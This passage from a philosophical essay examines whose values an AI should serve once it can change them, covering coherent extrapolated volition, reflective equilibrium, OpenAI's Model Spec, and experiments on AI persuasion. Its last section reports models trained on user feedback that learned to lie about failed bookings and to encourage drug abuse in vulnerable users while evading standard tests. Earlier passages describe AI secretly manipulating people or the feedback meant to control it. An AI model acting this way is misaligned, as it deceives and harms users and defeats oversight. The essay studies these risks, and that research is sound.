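Here E[θ_t | π] is the average of the preferences she might have at time t under π. The sum of Δ(t) over the whole period may not exceed a budget B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed δ_max.

In the town, let π₀ be leaving the residents alone (N), and let d be the total difference between two groups' scores for the three policies. Residents left alone give scores of 6, 5 and 3. The arts city's residents give 6, 3 and 4, so d is 3, and the immersed residents give 2, 1 and 9, so d is 14. A budget of 5 would allow the arts city and forbid the virtual worlds. Requiring reflective endorsement would do the reverse. The immersed residents would change nothing, but the arts city's residents would prefer N by 3 points, so a tolerance below 3 would rule out the arts city. Applying both limits would leave only N.

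Neither calculation takes into account how the AI changed people. A difference of 14 points counts the same whether it comes from classes or from drugs. Reflective endorsement is also close to the self-endorsement test with a small margin, and it relies on the judgment of people whom the AI has already influenced. The way the AI influences people affects the result mostly through the choice of baseline. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that the right comparison in education may be a human tutor. A tutoring AI could then change a pupil as much as a human tutor would have without using any of its budget, and designers who chose that baseline would already have decided that such changes are legitimate.

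Because the formula compares averages, it can also miss large changes. Suppose the baseline would leave a woman in the middle of a political scale, and an AI is equally likely to push her to either end. Her average position is still in the middle, so the measured influence is zero.

Inner coherence has a similar weakness. Alice's wish for fast food conflicts with her concern for her health, and an AI can end this conflict by soothing her concern until she stops caring. The better remedy, and the one intended in the paper, is to bring everyday goals back into line with deeper commitments. But the formula measures only the amount of conflict, so either remedy satisfies it.

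Epistemic integrity comes closer to judging the process itself, and it would probably forbid converting Bob, since the theories would give him false beliefs. But it covers only factual errors, and someone can come to love virtual worlds without believing anything false. It may also be too strict on teachers, who sometimes give beginners a simplified picture and correct it later.

*Constructive Alignment* doesn't claim that its constraints are the only correct ones, and it leaves the distances, tolerances and baseline for later work. It also acknowledges that how people would have developed without intervention is a poor standard when they were heading for addiction or violence.

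### Doing without a common answer

*Societal and technological progress* gives a more radical reason to focus on process. It rejects the assumption that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would converge on one set of values. It argues that some disagreements survive education and reflection, so there is no single human volition to discover. Societies hold together despite these disagreements through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. People may accept a judge's ruling against them because they regard the process as valid.

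The paper would therefore replace the question of how to align AI with human values with "How can we live together?" It recommends AI systems that take account of local context, let communities customize their norms, and keep adapting to feedback. Users, developers, platforms and regulators would share control over the systems.

If this is right, extrapolation may not give a single result even for people no AI has influenced. The top row of the town's table would then be an average of residents who would never agree, however long they reflected. This is a serious objection to treating that row as the town's true values. But a focus on peaceful coexistence doesn't by itself protect people from influence. An AI could reduce conflict by making everyone more alike, or too docile to object, so a further standard would have to rule this out.

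The paper also argues that standards of evidence differ between communities, just as other norms do. If so, epistemic integrity is harder to apply, because an AI that corrects people's factual errors would need to know whose standard of evidence to use.

### What developers tell their models

AI companies have begun to publish standards for how their models may influence people. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the first version included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Taken literally, this would rule out much of what a good tutor does. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a narrower rule in a later version, under which models should answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully "without promoting any particular agenda".

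OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. One of the revision's five core values is human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and the update adds defaults on supporting it. This standard resembles Constructive Alignment's empowerment constraint and fits tutoring much better than a ban on changing minds. It is also harder to check, because a model that persuades someone can often describe the persuasion as helping her understand.

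In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version philosophically similar to the old one. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. When an AI influences values, the difficult cases are ones like Finley's, where no one lies or quite makes a choice. The Model Spec also describes a goal more than current behavior, since OpenAI says its present models don't yet fully reflect the update, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

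In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also explains why it doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. If models used the company's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, OpenAI says, it would be judging morality at a very broad level. This is a reason to regulate a model's conduct instead of telling it which values people should end up with.

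Standards for individual conversations may not address the concern in Anthropic's constitution for Claude about how so many conversations together affect society. Even if each nudge were honest and easy to resist, millions of them could still make people more alike.

### Who judges the methods?

People's values include standards for acceptable influence, so an AI may be able to change those standards too. Suppose the AI could get the town's residents to love virtual worlds through open classes, AI companions that flatter them, or secret manipulation. The table gives made-up verdicts on which methods each group might accept after ideal reflection.

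| Whose standards | Open classes | Flattering companions | Secret manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents before the AI acts | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Residents after open classes | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Residents after flattering companions | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Residents after secret manipulation | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

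Every method of influence is acceptable to the people whose values it has shaped, so if later residents judge the methods, the AI can use any of them. This is the original problem again, applied to methods of influence instead of policies.

The AI could bring this about without breaking a rule. It could use open classes to argue that flattery is harmless, convince the residents, and then introduce the companions. Each step would satisfy the standards that applied at the time.

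The most direct reply is to fix the standards in advance, so that the top row applies forever. This brings back a fixed starting point, now for the standards used to judge changes in values. It is less restrictive, because residents may come to love or hate anything through approved methods. But ideas about acceptable influence can improve too. Many teachers once regarded beating children as a proper way to form their character. If the people of that time had fixed the standards, an AI would still have to treat values instilled by beating as legitimate.

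Another reply is to let people revise the standards through a procedure that the AI may not interfere with, such as a vote every ten years. This gives later residents a real say, but the procedure becomes the fixed starting point unless there is a further procedure for changing it. An AI that doesn't interfere with the vote still affects the voters, who may well vote to allow flattering companions after living with them for ten years.

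To prevent this, the designers would have to limit how the AI influences people between votes, which requires the standards that the vote is supposed to settle. They could instead keep some residents away from the AI and let only those residents vote. That would come close to judging by baseline values, and it would deny a vote to the people who live with the results.

*Societal and technological progress* considers a version of this worry, in which AI systems become powerful enough to manipulate the feedback meant to control them. It proposes decentralized feedback mechanisms that grow stronger when something tries to manipulate them. Spreading control should help, since an AI would have to win over many courts, communities and regulators instead of a single institution. But the paper doesn't explain how to build mechanisms that grow stronger under attack. These institutions may also be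 less independent than they look if the same few AI systems advise all of them.

The remaining reply is to accept partial standards. Designers could forbid the clearest abuses, such as deception, coercion and secret influence, and leave the rest to judgment and debate. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about a similar approach. They observe that people usually help each other in acceptable ways without a general theory of whose preferences count when preferences change, and they think AI assistants might learn to do the same.

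Partial standards don't fully escape the regress. If nobody may revise the list of abuses, the list is another fixed starting point, though a small one. If people may revise it, an AI can gradually persuade them to shorten it. Of the three replies, a short and permanent list still seems the easiest to defend, because it would constrain later generations least. Rousseau's lawgiver would object that a founder sometimes has to deceive people for their own good, but people can't argue about whether an AI should influence them in a certain way unless they know it is doing so.

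In the town, such a list would forbid secret manipulation and allow open classes. People would still disagree about the flattering companions, the method most like products people already use.

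## Whether idealized values can be defined by their own verdict

An AI that worked out the residents' idealized values and never revealed or acted on them would influence nobody, but it would still have to know what counts as ideal reflection. The residents might reach one verdict on flattering companions after ten years of reading good books alone and another after ten years of arguing with their neighbors.

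Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) leaves this choice to the people concerned. Yudkowsky wants their wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so the procedure should count only the desires and parts of a person's personality that the person would want it to count. For example, the AI would determine whether Fred wants a desire included in his volition before determining what kind of AI his volition favors.

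It makes sense to ask people how they want their values idealized, because no method is neutral, including calm, well-informed reflection. Franklin and colleagues point out that some people may feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and that emotional decisions can even be more consistent than unemotional ones. Someone who trusts her feelings would want a different extrapolation from someone who trusts only calm thought.

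But should the AI consult the wishes Fred has now, or the ones he would have after extrapolation? His present wishes may rest on mistakes about how he thinks best, and the purpose of extrapolation is to correct mistakes. Yet nobody can say what his extrapolated wishes are without first choosing a procedure. Let E be a procedure, and let T(E) be the procedure that people idealized by E would choose. If extrapolated people are to choose the procedure that extrapolates them, it has to satisfy

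E = T(E)

This looks like a definition of E, but it is really an equation to solve. Some equations have no solution, and others have many.

### Solitude or debate

Suppose there are only two procedures, ten years of solitude and ten years of debate. People's choices afterward could follow any of these patterns, among others.

| Pattern | After solitude, people would choose | After debate, people would choose | Solutions of E = T(E) |
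|---|---|---|---|
| Each group is loyal to its own procedure | Solitude | Debate | Both |
| Each group prefers the other procedure | Debate | Solitude | None |
| Both groups prefer debate | Debate | Debate | Debate |

All three are easy to imagine. People who reflect alone for years might come to distrust crowds, while people who spend years debating might decide that nobody thinks well alone. Or those who reflected alone might realize how many objections they had missed, while the debaters might suspect that they had only been following their friends. Debate might also be better, and both groups would see this.

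Philosophers know the first two patterns from puzzles about truth. The truth-teller is the sentence "This sentence is true". We can consistently suppose that it is true or that it is false, and nothing decides between the two. The liar is the sentence "This sentence is false". If it is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true, so neither answer is consistent. E has the truth-teller's problem when groups are loyal, and the liar's problem when groups prefer each other's procedure.

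The revision theory of truth, which Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap developed, treats a circular definition as a rule for revising guesses. We guess whether a sentence is true, work out what follows, take the result as the next guess, and repeat. The liar ("This sentence is false") switches between true and false forever, while the truth-teller ("This sentence is true") keeps whatever value we guessed. But "Either snow is white or this sentence is true" comes out true after one round, whatever the first guess, even though it refers to itself. A circular definition can therefore give a definite answer in some cases and none in others.

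So CEV's definition can be meaningful even though it refers to its own result. If both groups would choose debate, the definition picks out debate. Whether it works depends on what extrapolated people would choose, which nobody knows in advance. If each group would choose its own procedure, the revision theory gives no reason to prefer one first guess to another, and an AI that has to act needs such a reason.

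### Iterating from the present self

Yudkowsky starts the extrapolation from the people who exist now. He uses a made-up word, "flongy", to show why it needs a starting point. It is useless to ask how you would define "flongy" if you were flongier, because until the word has a meaning, nobody can say what a flongier person would be like. But you can ask how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster. Your answer describes a wiser self, and you can then ask how that self would define wisdom. Yudkowsky writes that the extrapolation has to work upward from the current self in this way, because it can't rely on an idealized self it hasn't yet reached.

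In symbols, the designers specify a first procedure E₀ without mentioning its result, and then compute

E₁ = T(E₀), E₂ = T(E₁), E₃ = T(E₂), and so on

until a round returns the procedure it began with. This is iteration instead of recursion. Each round uses only a procedure that the previous round has already supplied, so nothing in the definition is circular. The steady state, if there is one, satisfies E = T(E). If the equation has several solutions, the starting point determines which one the AI reaches. With loyal groups, an AI that starts from debate stays with debate.

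The first procedure doesn't have to be the best one. Yudkowsky compares it to an AI that is just good enough at programming to improve its own code. But he writes that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". The first procedure must be precise enough to run and must already work well enough to answer extremely complicated questions about what people want.

Novikov (2022), in *Humanity as an entity*, thinks CEV builds in too much by requiring that values be extrapolated and made coherent. His AI holds a model of human values and, wherever these conflict, asks the model how people would want the conflict resolved. He thinks extrapolation need not be built in, because people will ask for it if they want it. He concedes that the AI still needs some "seed" algorithm for resolving conflicts, because otherwise it would never produce an answer, and that its initial design affects the outcome.

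A reader of Novikov's post doubted that a model of human values would judge itself any better than it judges ordinary questions. Novikov replied that an AI forbidden to revise its method of resolving conflicts would be stuck forever with its designers' first guess. Suppose some groups altered themselves to care intensely about one issue, hoping to sway the AI. An AI with a fixed method might give in to them, whereas one that consulted people's views about such tactics could discount the change. This is a good reason to let people revise the method, but it doesn't show that the revisions will ever stop, or that they will reach the same result whatever the seed.

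### Whether the iteration settles

If there are finitely many procedures, the sequence must eventually return to an earlier one and repeat from there. It may settle on one procedure or cycle among several. For example, if people would always prefer the procedure they haven't been through, it alternates between solitude and debate forever. With infinitely many procedures, the sequence may never repeat, for instance if people always conclude that they should have reflected for one more year.

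The designers could impose a limit, but in the alternating case, stopping after twenty rounds gives one answer and stopping after twenty-one gives the other. Novikov expects people to stop the process themselves. He suggests that at some point an extrapolated person would say that becoming any smarter or more self-aware would destroy contradictions that make her who she is. This is plausible, but she might also ask to stop early because she was afraid of losing her faith, and later be glad if the AI had ignored her. If she decides when to stop, the result depends on which version of her asks first.

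Yudkowsky thinks that if people's extrapolated wishes are too chaotic, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than force an answer. He would let the AI try one alternative order of evaluation before concluding that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense. If the programmers reject the result, he would let them try perhaps three starting designs in total. Choosing among three gives them about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future, and he thinks anyone who needs more tries is incompetent. These limits keep the programmers from retrying until they get a result they like, but they can't make the sequence converge if it hasn't settled.

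Ethics has a similar regress, which The Philosophers' Magazine's *Should You Look Before You Leap* calls the guidance regress problem. Someone unsure which moral rule to follow asks an adviser, who gives her a meta-rule for such cases. When she doubts that too, he offers a meta-meta-rule. But the two rules may require different actions, and she can reasonably ask which one he meant.

Such a regress can still reach a definite answer if the disagreement shrinks at every level. Suppose the residents would give the arts city an 8 after solitude and a 4 after debate, and the AI has two rules for combining the scores. One takes the average. The other is more cautious and takes the score halfway between the average and the lower score. Since the AI doesn't know which rule is right, it applies both rules to the two scores, then applies both again to the new results.

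| Round | Averaging rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
| 3 | 5.375 | 5.3125 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size each time, and both columns approach 5⅓. So although the AI never finds out which rule is right, it no longer needs to know.

In general, this works if there are finitely many rules, each gives an answer in every case, and small changes in the scores never cause a sudden change in an answer. The AI must also trust the same rules to the same degree at every level, and all the scores must share a common scale. Most importantly, whenever the scores differ, every rule must give an answer strictly between the highest and lowest scores.

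A single rule that never compromises can determine the final score. If the cautious rule always took the lower score, the rounds would give 6 and 4, then 5 and 4, then 4.5 and 4, and both scores would converge to 4. This happens even if the AI gives the uncompromising rule a weight of only 1 percent, though it takes longer. If one rule always takes the lower score and another always takes the higher, the scores stay at 4 and 8. Convergence is therefore least certain among people whose ideals forbid compromise, who are also the people who most need it.

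### Different starting points

Yudkowsky accepts that different definitions of extrapolation, each good enough to start from, may lead to different "self-consistent attractors", which are end points that the iteration reaches from a range of starting points. He suggests that a CEV might survey the possible starting and end points and work out what humane philosophers would think of them on reflection. If one option clearly stood out, the AI could choose it. But the AI would need a procedure for extrapolating the philosophers, and the result might differ depending on whether that procedure started by having them reflect alone or debate.

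One of Yudkowsky's design choices shows how much can depend on the starting procedure. The AI could begin by giving each person what her own extrapolated wishes favor, or it could begin with a joint decision by everyone. Yudkowsky chooses the joint decision because people could later vote to replace it with individual control. Separately extrapolated individuals couldn't make the opposite switch, because they would have no way to rewrite the rules about how they affect each other, and a mistake in those rules would last forever. This is a sensible reason to prefer a starting procedure that people can later replace, and it doesn't depend on where the iteration ends.

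He also has a test of fairness, which is to imagine advising terrorists who are building a superintelligence and sincerely don't want to ruin the future. They would refuse to adopt your values, but you might advise them not to trust their present judgment, to extrapolate what they would want if they knew more, and to include the whole world. They would probably give you the same advice, since it is the best either side can hope to get the other to follow.

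*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) treats this story as an example of what is wrong with CEV. On its reading, the fundamentalists and the atheist accept each other's arguments and discover that they share a single extrapolated volition. The paper argues that humanity has no such hidden goal for AI to uncover, and that people instead have the detailed, particular morality of their own culture.

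This criticism is a little unfair to the story. The two sides agree on how to begin, each hoping the outcome will prove its own beliefs right, and Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such projects would have anything left to fight over. But the criticism does show the limits of the test. Two enemies can agree on a procedure because neither can predict its result. Their agreement gives them a reason to keep the bargain, but it isn't evidence that other fair procedures would have produced the same result.

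The philosophy of reflective equilibrium has a more exact version of this dependence. John Rawls used the term for a state in which someone's particular judgments and general principles fit together after she adjusts each in light of the other. Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun built a formal model of this process that scores each combination of commitments and theory by how well the theory accounts for the commitments, how systematic the theory is, and how faithful the commitments are to her initial ones. She picks the highest-scoring theory for her current commitments, then the highest-scoring commitments for that theory, and repeats these two steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change.

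If she changes her position only when this raises the total score, she must eventually stop, because the model has finitely many combinations of commitments and theory. But she may not stop at the best one. Suppose commitments C₁ with theory T₁ score 8, C₂ with T₂ score 9, and either mixture scores 5. If she starts with C₁, she adopts T₁ and never reaches the 9, because changing only her commitments or only her theory would lower the score by 3. And since faithfulness to the initial commitments raises the score, someone who accepts all the same arguments but starts with other commitments can end up with a different position.

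### Whether to trust the end point

A steady state is one that the people in it would not revise. Yudkowsky describes a case that suggests this isn't enough to give it authority. If 80 percent of extrapolated humanity would vote to exclude the other 20 percent from the extrapolation, those who remained might be entirely content with the new rule, and the iteration would have settled. He calls this "a real possibility", but he won't write a bill of rights into the starting design to prevent it, because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality on everyone. He predicts that humanity will add such rights later, and will say that nobody should ever have put them to a vote.

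An older objection to trusting idealized selves concerns full-information accounts of well-being, which hold, roughly, that what is good for someone is what she would want for herself if she knew everything relevant. The philosopher David Sobel argued that no single point of view can take in all the relevant experience. To compare two lives, she would need to know what it is like to live each one. But part of what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community is never having known anything else. If she lives through the alternatives one after another, the earlier ones change how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets each before starting the next, she must eventually remember them all to compare them, and it is unclear how someone with all those memories would react.

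Connie Rosati raised a related problem about personality. How someone responds to a vivid experience depends on her temperament, and a lifetime of additional experience would change it. Whoever specifies the ideal observer must decide which traits she keeps. If she keeps all her present traits, she may be unable to appreciate much of what she learns. If she keeps few of them, her advice comes from something like a well-informed stranger, and it is hard to see why the actual person should defer to it.

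These objections apply to the town. To judge the virtual worlds fairly, the extrapolated residents would need to know what living there is like. But ten modeled years in virtual worlds could change the modeled residents just as ten real years would change the real ones. A designer who decides which experiences go into the extrapolation, and in what order, is in much the same position as an AI that decides which experiences people have. Sealing the result in an envelope prevents anyone from influencing the real residents, but the designer can still influence the modeled residents, whose verdict the AI will follow.

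CEV has some protection against strange end points. Yudkowsky defines an extrapolation's distance as how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Suppose our very distant future selves have an 80 percent chance of prizing cheesecake for reasons we couldn't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Distance weakens an extrapolated "yes" much faster than an extrapolated "no". This makes strange end points less dangerous, but it does so by limiting their authority.

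In Yudkowsky's view, a coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) "has no moral authority", and he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match it. He recommends that it not argue with people or show them its reasoning. People who got used to consulting their extrapolated selves might one day find that they had no other way to reach an answer, and extrapolation needs people who can think about what matters without it.

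In his essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith doubts more generally that idealized attitudes can provide a privileged standard of value, unless different ways of idealizing a person happen to agree. The many hypothetical versions of her may well disagree, and she can't consult her idealized attitudes about which version to trust without first choosing an idealization. People can still make mistakes by the standards they already have, and they can choose to treat some process of reflection as authoritative, but they can't avoid choosing at some point.

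Reflection can still be useful. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) argues formally that someone who maximizes her current utility function does strictly worse than someone who first refines the values behind it. For example, a conflict between two values may disappear once she looks at her options more closely. This is a strong case for reflecting before acting, for an AI's designers as much as for anyone. But the argument measures improvement by how well the outcome serves the person's underlying values, so it doesn't show which kind of reflection to trust when two kinds lead to different underlying values.

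### Preferences about preferences

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that designers can't stop the regress by appealing to meta-preferences. If they ask people how to settle disagreements such as the one between solitude and debate, people will disagree about that too, because meta-preferences are themselves values. The designers can then either end the regress with an arbitrary choice or continue forever without getting a specification.

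He makes a similar reply to philosophers who think that rational procedures construct moral truths. If they were right, an AI could follow the correct procedure without anyone telling it the results. But Christine Korsgaard, T. M. Scanlon and Jürgen Habermas have proposed different procedures, and data about what people do can't show which is correct. Rational construction might also give different results in a world without AI and in one that AI has transformed, so the AI's effects on people are a difficulty here as well as the definition.

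Spizzirri's dilemma leaves out the possibility that people would choose debate whichever procedure they went through first, which would end the regress without an arbitrary choice. He gives good reasons to expect disagreement, since some values may have no common measure, but he doesn't prove that every regress of this kind must fail.

He himself hopes for a specification that is never final, in which continuing interaction between people and the AI can revise even the concepts they use to describe their values. This would avoid freezing a bad definition, but it would also let anything the AI does to people affect the definition. In one of his examples, an assistant must get its users' consent before taking important actions. Over time they come to trust it, because trusting users are easier to help, and they agree to things they would once have refused. The assistant has followed its rule,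 but "consent" no longer protects them as it was meant to.

*Position* describes CEV as "volitional all the way down", since the only test of a correct result is what humanity would want. But the extrapolation already depends on facts and on some standard of competent thinking, because without them people couldn't "know more" or think better. The paper proposes making accuracy and competence explicit requirements, which designers can test today against forecasts and outcomes.

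This removes part of the circularity. Nobody needs to ask Fred's extrapolated self whether the diamond is in box B, and a procedure that gave people false beliefs would fail even if they later endorsed it. But solitude and debate could both meet these requirements. People who reflected alone and people who debated might have equally accurate beliefs and still disagree about how much weight to give independence, loyalty or strong feeling.

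Other critics would give up the search for an end point. *Societal and technological progress* looks for ways to live together, and *Positive Alignment* takes as its target a messy collection of people and institutions with many different goals, which change as AI develops. Neither has to solve E = T(E). But any institution that reconciles those goals still needs rules, including rules for changing its rules, and people can disagree about those too. Most societies can live with this disagreement because they can keep arguing and amend their constitutions later, which they couldn't do if a superintelligence acted once and irreversibly.

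### Acting where every reasonable procedure agrees

Defenders of idealized values can answer much of this without solving the equation, by having the AI run many procedures and act only where all the reasonable ones agree. If the residents would want the AI to repair the flood defenses both after solitude and after debate, it doesn't matter which procedure is correct, or whether the residents would come out of each one preferring the other. The AI can repair the defenses even if the definition of E is paradoxical like the liar sentence. If the two procedures would lead the residents to disagree about flattering companions, the AI leaves companions alone.

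This reply is strong because many of the most important questions may be like the flood defenses. It is hard to think of a sane way of reflecting that would lead people to want an AI to turn them into paperclips. The rule also reduces the designers' power, since they can't authorize anything using only one procedure they favor.

It does leave the AI fewer permissible actions, particularly if the AI must also respect the different values its actions might produce. The town's table has four rows, each assuming a single way of idealizing the residents. Idealizing them through both solitude and debate would produce eight sets of scores, any of which could rule out an action.

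The rule also needs a list of reasonable procedures. Yudkowsky jokes about one that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes from its waving leaves. Someone could call this extrapolation, and if it were on the list, its result could block the flood defenses. This procedure is easy to exclude, but it is harder to decide about one that removes all anger, one that involves a religious conversion, or one that makes people a thousand times more intelligent.

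If the designers write the list of reasonable procedures, their judgment decides what the AI may do. If extrapolated people write it, the definition becomes circular again, one level up. We could call a procedure reasonable if people idealized by every reasonable procedure would accept it. Suppose one group is idealized by solitude and another by debate. If each group accepts only its own procedure, a list containing just solitude or just debate meets this definition. If both groups accept both procedures, only a list containing both meets it. For that, the groups only have to regard each other's way of thinking as reasonable, even if they reach different conclusions and prefer different procedures. This condition is much easier to meet than convergence, but it still excludes anyone who thinks that all honest reflection leads to her own creed.

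Robinson (2025) argues in *The AI-design regress* that designers who try to avoid arbitrary choices face a regress much like the one about moral uncertainty. She finds existing proposals for where to stop the regress either too arbitrary or too difficult to carry out, and offers a new strategy that she considers better.

Some arbitrary choices are safer than others. If the designers wrongly leave a procedure off the list, the AI may do something that many people would have rejected after careful thought, whereas wrongly including one may keep the AI from doing something useful. A list that is too long is the better mistake when nobody can undo the action, such as moving everyone permanently into virtual worlds. It could be the more dangerous mistake when the action is building flood defenses and the river is already rising. The designers therefore need to judge which errors are worse before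 they have agreed values to judge by.

Yudkowsky's remaining safeguard is an off switch. He thinks the programmers must not steer a running CEV toward results they like, but until the AI begins to act irrevocably, they may stop it or let a Last Judge review the outcome and decide whether to proceed. This could catch an error such as a potted plant on the list, but it also means that the final decision rests on a person's unextrapolated judgment.

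## Whether reflection would undo an AI's influence: the evidence

Designers could worry much less about whose values to extrapolate if people would end up with the same values whatever an AI had done to them. Suppose the town's residents would all reach the same values after enough reflection, whether they started as they were before the AI acted, after being left alone, or after years in an arts city or virtual worlds. The four rows of the town's table would then be identical, and starting, later and baseline values would all favor the same policy. Barring ties, that policy would also be the only self-endorsing one, and it would pass the unanimity test.

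The rival positions rely on different guesses about whether reflection would undo an AI's influence. People who want to fix the starting values and people who want a baseline without the AI both fear that the influence would survive. Those who defer to later values can agree that much of it would, but they expect what survives to be mostly learning. A standard based on how values change suggests the more specific prediction that people who find out how an AI influenced them will reject what it instilled by manipulation and keep what it taught them honestly.

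Nobody has measured idealized values, so all the evidence is indirect. It mostly concerns what people believe or report after minutes or hours, but ideal reflection might take years.

### How long persuasion lasts

The largest experiments measure political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with a language model. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model told to argue for a particular view, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, in the average condition, moved people 9.4 points further toward the model's view than a control group moved. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points. A month later, 36 to 42 percent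 of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

Support for political candidates moved less. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, over 2,300 Americans talked in 2024 for about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost 4 points toward him on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points toward her. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on this research, reports that roughly a third of the effect remained after a month.

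Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the longest follow-up, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, and the AI systems were more persuasive than every group. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the people whom the AI systems and humans had tried to persuade rated their opinions again. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, people whom an AI had tried to persuade gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group did. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered a new chance to donate and detected no effect.

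This gives a little hope that people recover from an AI's influence, but the effect may have faded because people forgot the AI's arguments rather than because they weighed them. A single conversation is also a poor proxy for consulting an assistant every day for years.

We may learn more about what ideal reflection would do from how the persuasion worked. The AI systems in the 2026 experiments made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

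Extrapolation should remove the part of these shifts that depends on falsehoods, and might even strengthen the part that depends on facts. The experiments provide much less evidence about an AI that changes what people care about.

### Correcting what an AI has taught

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether better information could undo an AI's influence. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory. The researchers then told these people that the AI had misled them, and another copy of the model rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where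 it had started.

A second experiment with ordinary GPT-4o gave a similar result. Belief rose by 11.9 points, then fell by 15.4 after the correction. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by just 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.0 when arguing against a theory. Accurate information favored the side arguing against the theories, as one would expect if informed people converge on matters of fact.

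But the correction was much easier than ideal reflection would be. It came soon after the conversation and rebutted the specific false claims, so people didn't have to find the mistakes themselves. It also left them more skeptical of the theories than they were at the start, which was usually an improvement because fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

An AI's influence may also spread to beliefs it never discussed. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes two experiments in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories about recent attacks on political figures. One to two months later, participants were less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories, but only in some analyses.

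### From opinions to values

Evidence about values is much thinner. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate, from 1 to 9, the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. The participants discussed four acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics.

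Among the 26 people who gave ratings both above and below 5, the average low rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. The average high rating fell from 7.5 to 7.1, then to 7.0. Ratings of the acts they had discussed with the other chatbot hardly changed, and people found the two chatbots about equally convincing.

An influence that lasts two weeks without weakening is more worrying than one that fades, but this was a small study. The persuasive chatbot also always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat them. The comparison ratings started near the middle on average, so they would have drifted less. Teng and colleagues report that they ruled out this drift as the explanation through further analyses. Ratings of particular acts are also a narrow measure of someone's values, and the same conversations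 had inconsistent effects on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some participants first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend a decision or promote any values. The others read a fixed list of considerations written by AI. Everyone then completed a questionnaire on their general priorities, which measured the relative importance of 19 values.

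Compared with people who had read the list, people who had talked with a chatbot put more weight on personal concerns relative to social ones. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot, and came mainly from values connected with status and success. After the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had shrunk to nearly zero.

The change was brief, but all three chatbots moved people in the same direction. If every popular assistant influences people in the same way, comparing their users with one another won't reveal the influence. Rahman and colleagues also cite evidence that just asking people to reflect on their values can change the priorities they report, so reflection may create some of the values it seems to uncover.

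### Influence that nobody asked for

In most of these experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade people. An AI can also learn to influence them without instructions if doing so helps it win approval, as recommenders in the 2022 simulations did when they planned ahead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn positive ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate those users. A travel-booking model learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded, and a model acting as a therapist learned to encourage drug abuse and violence in users who wanted approval for them.

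The researchers then made only 2 percent of the therapy users easy to exploit in this way. The model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement while treating everyone else appropriately. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. When the researchers used another AI to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking model stopped lying about its failures and learned to talk users out of traveling instead.

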